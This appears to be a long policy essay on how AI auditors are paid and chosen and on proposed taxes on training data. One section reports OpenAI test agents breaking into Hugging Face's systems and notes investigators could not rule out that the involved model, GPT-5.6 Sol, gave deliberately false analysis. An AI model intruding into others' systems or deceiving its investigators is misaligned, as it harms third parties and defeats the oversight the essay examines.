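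But the report can also hurt the company that commissioned it. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit may become a roadmap for regulators by exposing unresolved risks or gaps between policy and practice, and that its findings may become evidence in litigation. The Illinois law doesn't excuse an audited developer from any duty under other laws. Cooley also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. This suggests that a company might limit the damage by routing its frankest internal assessments through lawyers and leaving the auditor with the rest.

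An auditor's willingness to record failures will strongly affect whether an audit exposes a careless developer or protects it. In Illinois, the developer that would be hurt by such a finding also chooses and pays the auditor.

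## Who pays the auditor and how payment affects what is reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that studies the most capable AI agents, and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment for the work but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models. The team used about $400,000 in credits to analyse more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long.

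METR could spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's models. It relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that some of Sol's analysis was deliberately false. With cash, METR could have paid for a competitor's model, although OpenAI might have refused to let METR send its transcripts to another company.

OpenAI also had a say in what the public would read. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, which excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. As a safeguard, METR opened the report with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions. In a footnote, METR disclosed that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want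 to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because METR's future access and free tokens depend on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter also thought METR had done a great job within those limits. What happened during the inquiry partly supports METR. When METR pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about four times as many transcripts, though the decision to give more access was OpenAI's.

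Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, discusses the donated credits alongside SB 813. Under SB 813, the state still has to write its criteria for verifiers, which could settle whether a verifier may accept free computing from a company it examines.

### What an auditor can lose

METR was not paid a fee, but it could have lost access. An auditor risks losing different things depending on how the audit is funded.

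| Source of the money | Who selects the auditor | What a harsh report can cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a fee | The developer | The next contract |
| The developer, through free credits and access | The developer, by invitation | The next invitation and the computing needed for the work |
| Philanthropists | The auditor offers itself, but the developer must admit it | Access, though salaries continue while donors approve |
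| Taxpayers, through a yearly budget | The government, which may do the work itself | Budget, leadership or permission to publish, if the report embarrasses the government |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | The public body that receives the levy | Little at once, though the industry may lobby for a smaller levy |
| A pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Little, unless developers can leave the fund |
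| An insurer | The insurer | Little, because the insurer wants to know what it is covering |

### Donations

METR lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

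Donations let an auditor choose its own questions and publish findings a developer dislikes without losing its income. But they can't make a developer grant access, and donors decide which risks receive attention. METR concentrates on whether developers might lose control of their systems, so a different organisation would have to study other risks, such as a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users. A donor may also own shares in a developer, so a published list of donors helps readers spot conflicts of interest.

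Funding also limits how much of this work can be done. Barnes wrote that fundraising constrained METR's hiring, especially because AI companies were offering such high pay. An auditor funded by donations therefore has to raise enough to compete with the salaries at the companies it examines. Donors might fund a few investigations a year, but yearly audits of every large developer would cost much more, and donors can withdraw at any time.

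### When the developer pays

By contrast, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field has developed better mechanisms. It refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also turns down separate grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates and keeps staff with a financial interest in a client away from that client's evaluation.

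Charging fees lets an auditor hire more people as demand grows. Free audits make charities pay a cost that belongs to some of the best-funded companies in the world. Apollo's rules also prevent the crudest abuse, a bonus for a good result, but they can't stop an auditor from hoping to be hired again.

The same hope affects organisations that do evaluations as a sideline. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 among its funded work. The list lets readers discount Epoch AI's findings about those companies, but disclosure doesn't change what the organisation would lose by offending a client.

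A little arithmetic shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose an auditor finds a serious failing. If it reports the failing, the chance of losing the client rises by d, and the client's future business is worth F in profit. If it stays silent, someone may discover the omission, with probability v, and the auditor then loses P through fines, a revoked licence or the departure of other clients. Honesty pays only if

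v·P > d·F.

With invented values of d = 0.5, F = $10 million and v = 5%, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $100 million. If someone rechecked enough audits to raise v to 25%, the penalty would only have to exceed $20 million. If the developer had no influence over who audited it next year, d would be close to zero, so even a small penalty would make honesty worthwhile.

A large accounting firm has thousands of other clients who might leave after a scandal, which makes P large. A specialist in frontier AI may have only three or four possible clients, so each one accounts for a large part of its income. F is then large relative to everything else the firm owns, and the firm could go bankrupt before paying a $100 million penalty.

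The White House accord of September 2026 lets developers choose their assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord asks for outside assessors without defining who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could satisfy it by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or by agreeing on a narrow scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent reviews of their quality. Schellman sells this kind of assessment, and stricter qualifications could help it against less established competitors, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

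### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether paying auditors differently makes them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants must commission a yearly environmental audit. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years.

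The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Plants in the new system no longer chose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central pool paid each one a fixed fee. Technical staff from engineering colleges then did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

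Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting auditors who were more honest.

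Average emissions from the plants also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread among plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. This reduction matters more for policy than truthful reporting does, because a truthful report does little for a plant's neighbours if the plant keeps polluting as before.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the central pool but still let companies choose their auditors would have no particular reason to expect the same result.

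### From smokestacks to AI models

When frontier developers hire their own auditors, the auditors have the same reason to please their clients as those hired by the Gujarat plants, and probably a stronger one, because there are far fewer clients. But fewer clients also means fewer audits to check, and a state with ten frontier audits a year could afford to have a second team thoroughly re-examine two or three of them.

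Back-checks are harder for AI, though, because some findings depend on judgment. A second auditor could rerun a test on a stored copy of a model or look up a dated record, just as a technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. But two competent people may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, so a regulator could not treat every disagreement as evidence of dishonesty. It could pay auditors for accuracy only on findings that someone can verify.

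Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. If only three firms can examine a frontier developer and one of them helped design its controls, only two remain to choose from. Frequent changes of auditor are also inefficient, because each new team needs time to learn how a complicated company works. Appointments of several years would reduce this problem and would be fairly safe as long as the developer could neither end nor renew them.

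Enforcement differs too. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report could lead to serious losses for the owner. The fines in Illinois are tiny compared with a frontier developer's spending. Better payment rules could therefore make AI audits more truthful but change developers' behaviour much less than the experiment changed the plants' behaviour.

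### Letting someone else choose the auditor

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed an AI auditing system close to Gujarat's in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 28, 2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to act between developers and auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, fund the audits from industry fees, and assign an auditor to each job.

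Each part deals with a different weakness. Accreditation keeps out incompetent firms, which neutral assignment alone would still send to some developers. Paying fees through a common fund gives new firms income before they have built up a list of clients. Assignment prevents developers from rewarding leniency with another contract. In the formula above, accreditation that the clearinghouse can withdraw raises P, and assignment lowers d.

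The proposal has no obvious counterpart to the back-checks in Gujarat, although oversight of the auditing firms could include them. Without back-checks, v would stay low. An assigned auditor would have less reason to lie for the developer, but might still do superficial work because nobody would notice.

A bigger problem is that the fee would be voluntary. Developers that expect a bad report have the strongest reason to stay out, and a company that joined could leave after a harsh audit. The clearinghouse would then lose a contributor because of the auditor's report, which brings back some of the pressure that assigning auditors was supposed to remove. Multi-year commitments would help, as would a benefit only for members, such as easier access to government contracts, but a compulsory fee would solve the problem more simply.

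The Federation of American Scientists' argument for private auditors starts from recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect such decisions to erode agencies' neutral technical oversight, so they would have agencies supervise private auditors instead. This would reduce the government's influence over any one report, but the president could still pressure the leadership of a federal clearinghouse, which would control every auditor's accreditation and assignments.

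A fund outside the government would avoid that danger. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a pooled fund under an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would also ease the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pay for something jointly. The plan would require assessors to have experience in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong security of their own. The AI Safety Fund, initially run by the non-profit Meridian Institute, is a small precedent. But a private fund cannot make a developer pay or open its files, so it would depend even more on the companies' willingness to take part.

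Insurers could also choose auditors. An insurer loses money if it believes a flattering report, so it has reason to hire a strict auditor. But it pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little reason to fund an investigation of a far larger catastrophe, or of harms the policy excludes. An insurer eager to win customers might also accept a weaker audit.

In one early arrangement, an insurance business takes part in auditing through a standard. Desai reports that the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, has joined with AIUC, a company that also arranges insurance for AI agents. Together they offer an ordinary security audit combined with technical tests of AI agents, which auditors repeat every quarter. The audited company would normally still pay for the certificate, so the insurer's interest in accuracy has more influence on the criteria than on the choice of auditor.

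### Regulatory markets and the trouble with bounties

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed giving private auditors a larger role through a system called regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of failure, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators, and competition would encourage them to develop better detection methods than a government department could.

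Regulators would compete for companies while the companies competed for customers, and the easiest way for a regulator to attract a company might be to go easy on it. So the government needs a way to reward good regulators, but it can't directly see which ones are good. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found in *Both Eyes Open* that paying regulators for each violation they catch can destroy the market for thorough regulation, even though this looks efficient because the public would pay only for results.

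In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely, which costs money and slows them down. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and others do so only under a thorough regulator.

Bova and colleagues then compare the bounty with a "vigilant incentive," in which the government pays every regulator in advance but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. In their main example, thoroughness costs the regulator 1 unit of profit and the reward is 1.2 units. A thorough regulator detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. Their formulas give the regulator these profits.

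| Behaviour of the companies | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The result follows from the bottom row. A thorough regulator makes adaptable companies behave safely, so it has nobody to catch, earns no bounty and loses the full cost of its investment. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the regulator never collects it. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to unsafe development. With the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because nothing goes wrong, while a careless one has to return it.

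The difference is like that between paying a night watchman for each burglar caught and paying a wage that stops if a burglar gets past. A watchman whose presence keeps burglars away would earn nothing if paid per catch.

The table also shows where the vigilant incentive fails. If all companies are safe anyway, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe companies can return. If all companies are unsafe whatever happens, being thorough again doesn't earn a regulator more, because it keeps its reward only if it catches both of two competing companies, which has a 36% chance. For these reasons, only some regulators became thorough when Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers.

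When companies adapt, the vigilant payment g must satisfy

g > c/(1 − q²),

where c is the extra cost of being thorough and q is the careless regulator's chance of detecting an unsafe company. With c = 1 and q = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If careless regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33. In that case the public would also gain less from paying for thoroughness.

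Paying more than about 2.8 units would make thoroughness profitable even when every company was unsafe, and many more regulators would invest in it. But they would also slow down companies whose projects carried little risk, which is overregulation under the model's definition. A detection rate of about 60% worked best in the main example, because a higher rate made companies cautious even where society would have gained from faster development. Bova and colleagues also concluded that, when the risks are uncertain, a regulatory market balances safety against overregulation better than a government that regulates companies directly. That comparison depends on the model's measures of risk and benefit, and a government that feared a very large catastrophe would tolerate more overregulation.

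The calculation assumes that the government discovers every violation the regulator missed. If it discovers only a fraction v of them, with q = 0 and c = 1, a careless regulator keeps its payment with probability 1 − v, and being thorough is more profitable only if g > 1/v. If the government finds a quarter of the missed violations, for example, the payment has to be more than four times the cost of being thorough. The vigilant incentive therefore needs something like the back-checks in Gujarat, and a government that hoped to save money by leaving all the expertise to private firms couldn't operate it.

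Bova and colleagues also assume that companies can't pay a regulator to be lenient or switch to an easier one, so their result concerns how hard regulators look, not whether they report what they find. A market in which companies choose their regulators would still need some protection against shopping for leniency. Having a clearinghouse assign regulators would provide it, but would also reduce the competition for customers that was supposed to produce better methods.

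In the version now popular in American politics, participation is voluntary. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive market of licensed verifiers that companies can choose to use, as they can under California's SB 813. Participants would gain a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. Because unsafe companies can stay out, rewarding vigilance would improve the regulation only of those that join.

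Panelists in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* said that industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak and that venture capital was hesitant to invest. This is a problem for advocates of a market in audits, because a new auditing firm with few customers is poorly placed to risk offending one. Compulsory audits or guaranteed public payments would strengthen the firm's position.

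### Public evaluators and their budgets

Taxpayers can pay for evaluations directly. In the United States, the main public evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The agreement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* gives CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), that sum is part of $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has a total budget of $1.85 billion.

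At the prices METR used for its estimate, the computing for 25 investigations like METR's would use up the entire $10 million, leaving nothing for salaries. CAISI can work with more than its budget suggests because companies have cooperated with it. CyberScoop reports that CAISI began informally testing models with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic early in the Trump administration. But if developers provide the models and computing for free, a public body can come to depend on their goodwill, as METR does.

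Public funding makes the government, rather than the developer, the auditor's paymaster. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The pause kept the results from buyers, insurers and courts. It also stopped work that had political support. That same month, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the center for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones.

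CAISI's director left in July after three months. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to also report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. These events show that an evaluator can lose control of its publications and its reporting line without any developer changing its budget, though they don't prove that anyone changed a technical finding.

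In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The law would make the center harder to abolish, but authorisation only permits the spending. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation, usually every year, and could cut it after an unpopular report. A right to publish its findings on a fixed schedule would cost almost nothing and would protect the center from pressure to delay or withhold them.

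### What a levy would cost

A levy on developers could provide steadier money. The necessary rate is

t = (N·C + A)/R,

where N is the number of audits a year, C is the cost of each, A is the cost of administration and back-checks, and R is the developers' combined revenue. Suppose a government wants ten thorough audits at $5 million each and allows $10 million for administration, about as much as CAISI's whole allocation for 2026. The total is $60 million. The cost of an audit is a guess, since no developer has yet undergone a compulsory one, but it would pay for far more work than three investigators can do in six days.

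OpenAI's revenue alone gives a cautious estimate of the levy rate needed. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. A levy of 0.3% on that sum would raise the $60 million. The actual rate would be lower, because the figure is nearly a year old and leaves out every other developer. If the companies that pay have combined revenue of $100 billion, the rate falls to 0.06%, or to 0.21% if audits cost $20 million each.

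A levy proportional to revenue also helps smaller developers. A company that has just crossed the Illinois threshold of $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue if it had to buy a $5 million audit itself, but would pay $300,000 under a 0.06% levy. The largest companies would cover most of the difference, which is reasonable if the danger grows with size but less so if a small developer takes unusual risks.

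A levy like this would pay for information but would not by itself make a developer more cautious. It would fund about six times as much evaluation as Congress has allowed CAISI this year, so the obstacles are much more political and practical than financial.

### The precedent of the accounting regulator

The United States already has a comparable levy in finance. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An annual fee on those companies, later extended to brokers and dealers, pays for nearly all of the board's work. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, must approve the budget and the fee.

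The board first decides how much it needs and then divides the bill, mostly in proportion to the companies' market value, so its income doesn't shrink when share prices fall. A levy fixed at a percentage of AI revenue would bring in less during a downturn, when developers might be tempted to cut their safety budgets. An AI levy could instead set the total first and recalculate the rate every year, as the board does.

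The precedent supports only part of the case for an AI levy. The fee pays for supervision of auditors, but each listed company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. The board makes hiding a failing riskier by raising v and P, but the client largely keeps its power to dismiss the auditor. A levy that also paid for the audits and assigned the auditors would go further. Illinois is closer to the older arrangement, because developers there will share the state's administrative costs but hire their own auditors.

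Independent income doesn't prevent capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. People move between regulators and industry, and industry pays better. The accounting firm KPMG hired former employees of the board, and some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. A firm with such a list can tidy the files for those audits and neglect the rest. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that included misuse of this information.

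The danger is probably greater in AI, where few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. A waiting period before auditors can join a company they have examined would help, but it would make auditing a less attractive career. The levy could fund higher salaries to compensate. Auditors could also draw the sample for back-checks at the last moment, so there would be no list to leak.

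A dedicated fee also doesn't protect an overseer from politics. Congress created the accounting board in 2002 to be independent of the firms it inspects. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision and the board survived.

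## Taxes on accumulated data: how the charge would be calculated

A data tax would be charged on the data a company collects, holds or uses for training. It would directly raise the cost of training a model, which a levy to fund audits would barely change. Supporters of a data tax have different aims, and each aim calls for a different tax base. Some want to slow the largest training runs, some want companies to pay for harm to privacy, and others want the public to share in the value of data that people supplied for free.

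The base of the tax should depend on its purpose. A tax meant to slow training should be based on the size of the training run, so that it falls mainly on companies like a developer that trains a huge model on old books and scientific papers. A privacy tax should be based on what the data reveals, so that it falls hardest on companies like a data broker that sells a one-gigabyte file showing where ten million people sleep and worship. A flat charge per gigabyte would cost that broker almost nothing, even though its file reveals more about living people than a whole library does. A tax meant to share the value of data should be based on revenue or profit, so that a social network earning billions from advertising would pay a large part of it.

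### The formula of Sammet and Wale

In 2023 Joshua Sammet and William Wale proposed a tax to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). They wrote the proposal for a hackathon. No government has adopted it, but it is specific enough to test.

Sammet and Wale rejected a flat charge per byte because it would hit harmless work. A researcher who counted the most common English words on the whole internet would owe a fortune. They therefore multiply the data by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of parameters, while a word count needs none. The fee for a model with P parameters and D bytes of training data is

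Fee(P, D) = max(P × D × γ − T, 0).

Here γ (gamma) is the rate, which can differ between text, images and other kinds of data, and T is a threshold that exempts small projects. The tax on a round of training is the fee for the final state minus the fee for the starting state:

Tax = Fee(P, D_final) − Fee(P, D_start).

A model trained from scratch has a starting fee of zero. A company that continues training someone else's model pays only for what it adds.

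To find γ, Sammet and Wale chose the bill they wanted. They set T to zero and used figures for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT: 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes (TB) of text. A tax of $1 billion, which they put at 200 times the cost of the training run, gives

γ = 10^9 / (175×10^9 × 45×10^12) ≈ 1.27×10^-16 dollars per parameter-byte.

They then applied the same rate to Cancer-Net SCb, a model for detecting skin cancer in photographs. It has 800,000 parameters and was trained on 7.2 gigabytes of images, so the tax on it would be 73 cents.

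Most of that contrast comes from the parameters. GPT-3 has 6,250 times as much data as the medical model but about 219,000 times as many parameters. A specialised model with many parameters would still incur a large charge. For example, the charge on a genetics model with 40 billion parameters and 9 TB of DNA sequences would be about $46 million, although the model can't hold a conversation. A lower γ for DNA would fix this case, but somebody would then have to set a rate for every other type of data, such as video and computer code, and companies would argue about which category their data belonged in.

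### Which bytes count

The 45 TB figure overstates how much text GPT-3 was trained on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives it as the size of the compressed web text before filtering. After OpenAI filtered out low-quality pages, 570 GB remained. Taxing only that text would cut the charge from $1 billion to about $12.7 million.

Even the 570 GB figure is ambiguous. The paper equates it to about 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is 1.4 bytes per token, whereas a token of English usually takes about four, so the 570 GB was probably also compressed. The model was not trained on all of this text, either. Its 300 billion training tokens included less than half of the filtered web text but more than three passes through Wikipedia.

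| What the tax counts | Amount of data | Tax at the proposed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed web text before filtering | 45 TB | $1,000 million |
| Filtered web text, at its published size | 570 GB | $12.7 million |
| Filtered web text, at four bytes per token | 1.6 TB | $36 million |
| All text processed in training, including repeats | 1.2 TB | $27 million |

A legislature could keep the $1 billion target by making γ 79 times as high to suit the 570 GB. The skin cancer model would still owe only $58, but a larger language model, with 405 billion parameters and about 60 TB of text, would owe $244 billion. At the original rate, the larger model would owe $3.1 billion, roughly a third of what Josh You estimated that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The choice of which bytes to count therefore determines whether the tax is a heavy expense or large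 enough to act as a ban.

The stage at which data is counted also affects how companies behave. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion web documents. General quality filters removed 76% of the pool, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. A developer taxed on raw data could have a supplier do the filtering and buy only the remainder, while a developer taxed only on the data used in training would have a reason to filter more strictly. Either way, the tax bill would fall without making the model less capable. The model might even improve, because OpenAI found that lightly filtered web text was of lower quality than curated collections.

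### Training in stages

Once a model is above the threshold, T cancels out of the subtraction, so the tax is γ × P × the added data. Each gigabyte added to a 175-billion-parameter model costs about $22,000 in tax. That would matter to a university laboratory adapting the model to its own field, but hardly to a large company.

The subtraction also stops a developer from saving money by dividing the data into small batches. Each stage starts from the fee at which the previous one ended, so the payments add up to the fee for the finished model. But this requires a record of everything the model has already learned from. Sammet and Wale suggest that, with a linear formula, an inspector could work from the new data alone, but this is true only if there is no threshold. Suppose T is $10 million and a developer trains GPT-3 on its 45 TB in 100 equal batches. The charge on each batch is exactly $10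 million before the threshold is deducted, so an inspector who assessed each batch separately would collect nothing, while the full formula yields $990 million.

The formula has another gap, because it uses the final number of parameters in both fees. A developer could train a model with 17.5 billion parameters on 44 TB for $98 million, enlarge it to 175 billion parameters, and train it on one more terabyte for $22 million. The total is $120 million instead of $1 billion, because the second calculation gives credit for the first 44 TB as if the developer had paid the large model's fee on them. The enlarged model might not be as good as one trained at full size throughout, but the gap is easy to close by calculating the starting fee from the number of parameters the model had at the start.

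Critics also suggested that a developer could train a large model in pieces and combine them afterwards. If a developer makes ten models of 17.5 billion parameters and trains each on all 45 TB, the bill stays at $1 billion. It falls to $100 million only if each model also gets just a tenth of the data. Sammet and Wale doubted that a system built this way could learn functions as complex as a single large model can. If such a system could, the tax authority would have to treat models that work together as one.

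Nonlinear formulas, such as one that squares the number of parameters, could target the largest models more precisely. Sammet and Wale preferred a linear fee because nobody knows how large a model has to be to be dangerous. Suppose the fee is $1 trillion at the size believed to be dangerous, and then someone builds an equally dangerous model with half the parameters. The linear fee would still be $500 billion, while a squared one would drop to $250 billion and a steep exponential one could drop to almost nothing.

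### Why data volume is a poor measure of risk

Sammet and Wale's tax rises with the size of the model and its dataset, regardless of the danger. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same amount. Removing a gigabyte of text about making viruses more dangerous would save the developer of a 175-billion-parameter model $22,000, the same as removing a gigabyte of recipes. Adding a gigabyte of examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests would cost $22,000. These sums are too small to change anyone's plans, but they show that the tax doesn't reward the most useful choices about data.

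A model's danger may also depend more on its distance from the frontier than on its absolute size. One critic of the proposal argued that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds far more risk than the companies that later match it. A constant tax suits cars because each additional car does roughly as much harm as the last, but this isn't true of models with similar capabilities. The critic suggested taxing only models with at least 30% as many parameters as the current leader, in proportion to the number of parameters above that threshold. If the leader had a trillion parameters, a model with 400 billion would be taxed on 100 billion of them. If the leader then grew to two trillion, a new model with 400 billion would pay nothing.

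It would be reasonable to charge companies behind the leader less, but not to exempt them. When a second or third company has a dangerous model, more people have access to it, and a close rival pushes the leader to hurry. Parameter counts would also be hard to use as a measure if leading developers can keep them secret.

The same critic thought that a tax was the wrong tool for so few companies, probably fewer than five with a realistic chance of winning the race. A government could instead require permission for each very large training run. This would guard better against catastrophic risk, because a rich developer can pay a tax and go ahead. But officials would have to judge each run, whereas a tax leaves that decision to the company and raises money either way.

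Progress in training methods is a more serious difficulty. By a common rule of thumb, the number of computing operations needed to train an ordinary model is six times its parameters times its training tokens. At four bytes per token, Sammet and Wale's tax therefore comes to about $8.5 billion for 10^26 operations, and it rises and falls with the amount of computing used. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if the tax on a model were $1 billion this year, the tax on an equally capable model would be $167 million next year, $28 million the year after and less than $5 million the year after that.

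Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Sammet and Wale expected γ to need continual adjustment. It would have to rise sixfold every year to keep the tax on a given capability constant. Small models would still be taxed lightly after three such increases, with the tax on the skin cancer model reaching $158. But a political system that takes years to change a tax rate might not be able to raise γ every year.

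The argument from algorithms has a partial reply. Many improvements help only in large training runs, so a tax that discouraged large runs would also reduce the benefit of better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a design might be 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about six times as much computing at 10^15 operations and 28 times as much at 10^17. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The tax would therefore slow progress somewhat, though less than its supporters hoped, and nobody has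 measured by how much.

### Training with little outside data

A developer can also improve a model without collecting much more text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The model writes most of the material itself. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137.

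Equal loss does not prove that two models used equal amounts of data, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the scores come from tests with different settings. But the pattern extends beyond one pair of models. Epoch AI has found that the frontier of its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

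Suppose a developer gives a 175-billion-parameter model a gigabyte of problems, and the model generates a trillion tokens while solving them. The developer owes $22,000 if the tax counts only the problems, but $89 million if it counts the model's own text, which is about 4 TB. The broader rule closes the loophole, but it makes the tax in effect a charge on computing, and the inspector has to measure every run rather than every dataset.

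The narrower rule could make matters worse. Kaplan objected that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, on smaller pretrained models. A tax on outside data would encourage the same shift by making that data more expensive.

Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, offers another way to reduce the tax. The formula counts these bytes, but a few well-chosen ones can replace many others. A developer could pay $1 billion to train a strong model, have it write 500 GB of lessons, and train a 20-billion-parameter model on them for $1.3 million. Competitors who obtained the lessons could do the same without paying for the strong model. To prevent this, the tax would have to assign synthetic data part of the bill for the model that wrote it.

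### Moving abroad and sparing incumbents

A developer could also avoid the tax by training a model in a country without it and bringing the finished model back. Critics pointed out that carbon taxes, the obvious precedent, have never become global. Sammet and Wale proposed an international body modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Within each country, owners of AI chips would have to record which models the chips trained and how much data they processed, and operators who switched off the recording would face heavy penalties.

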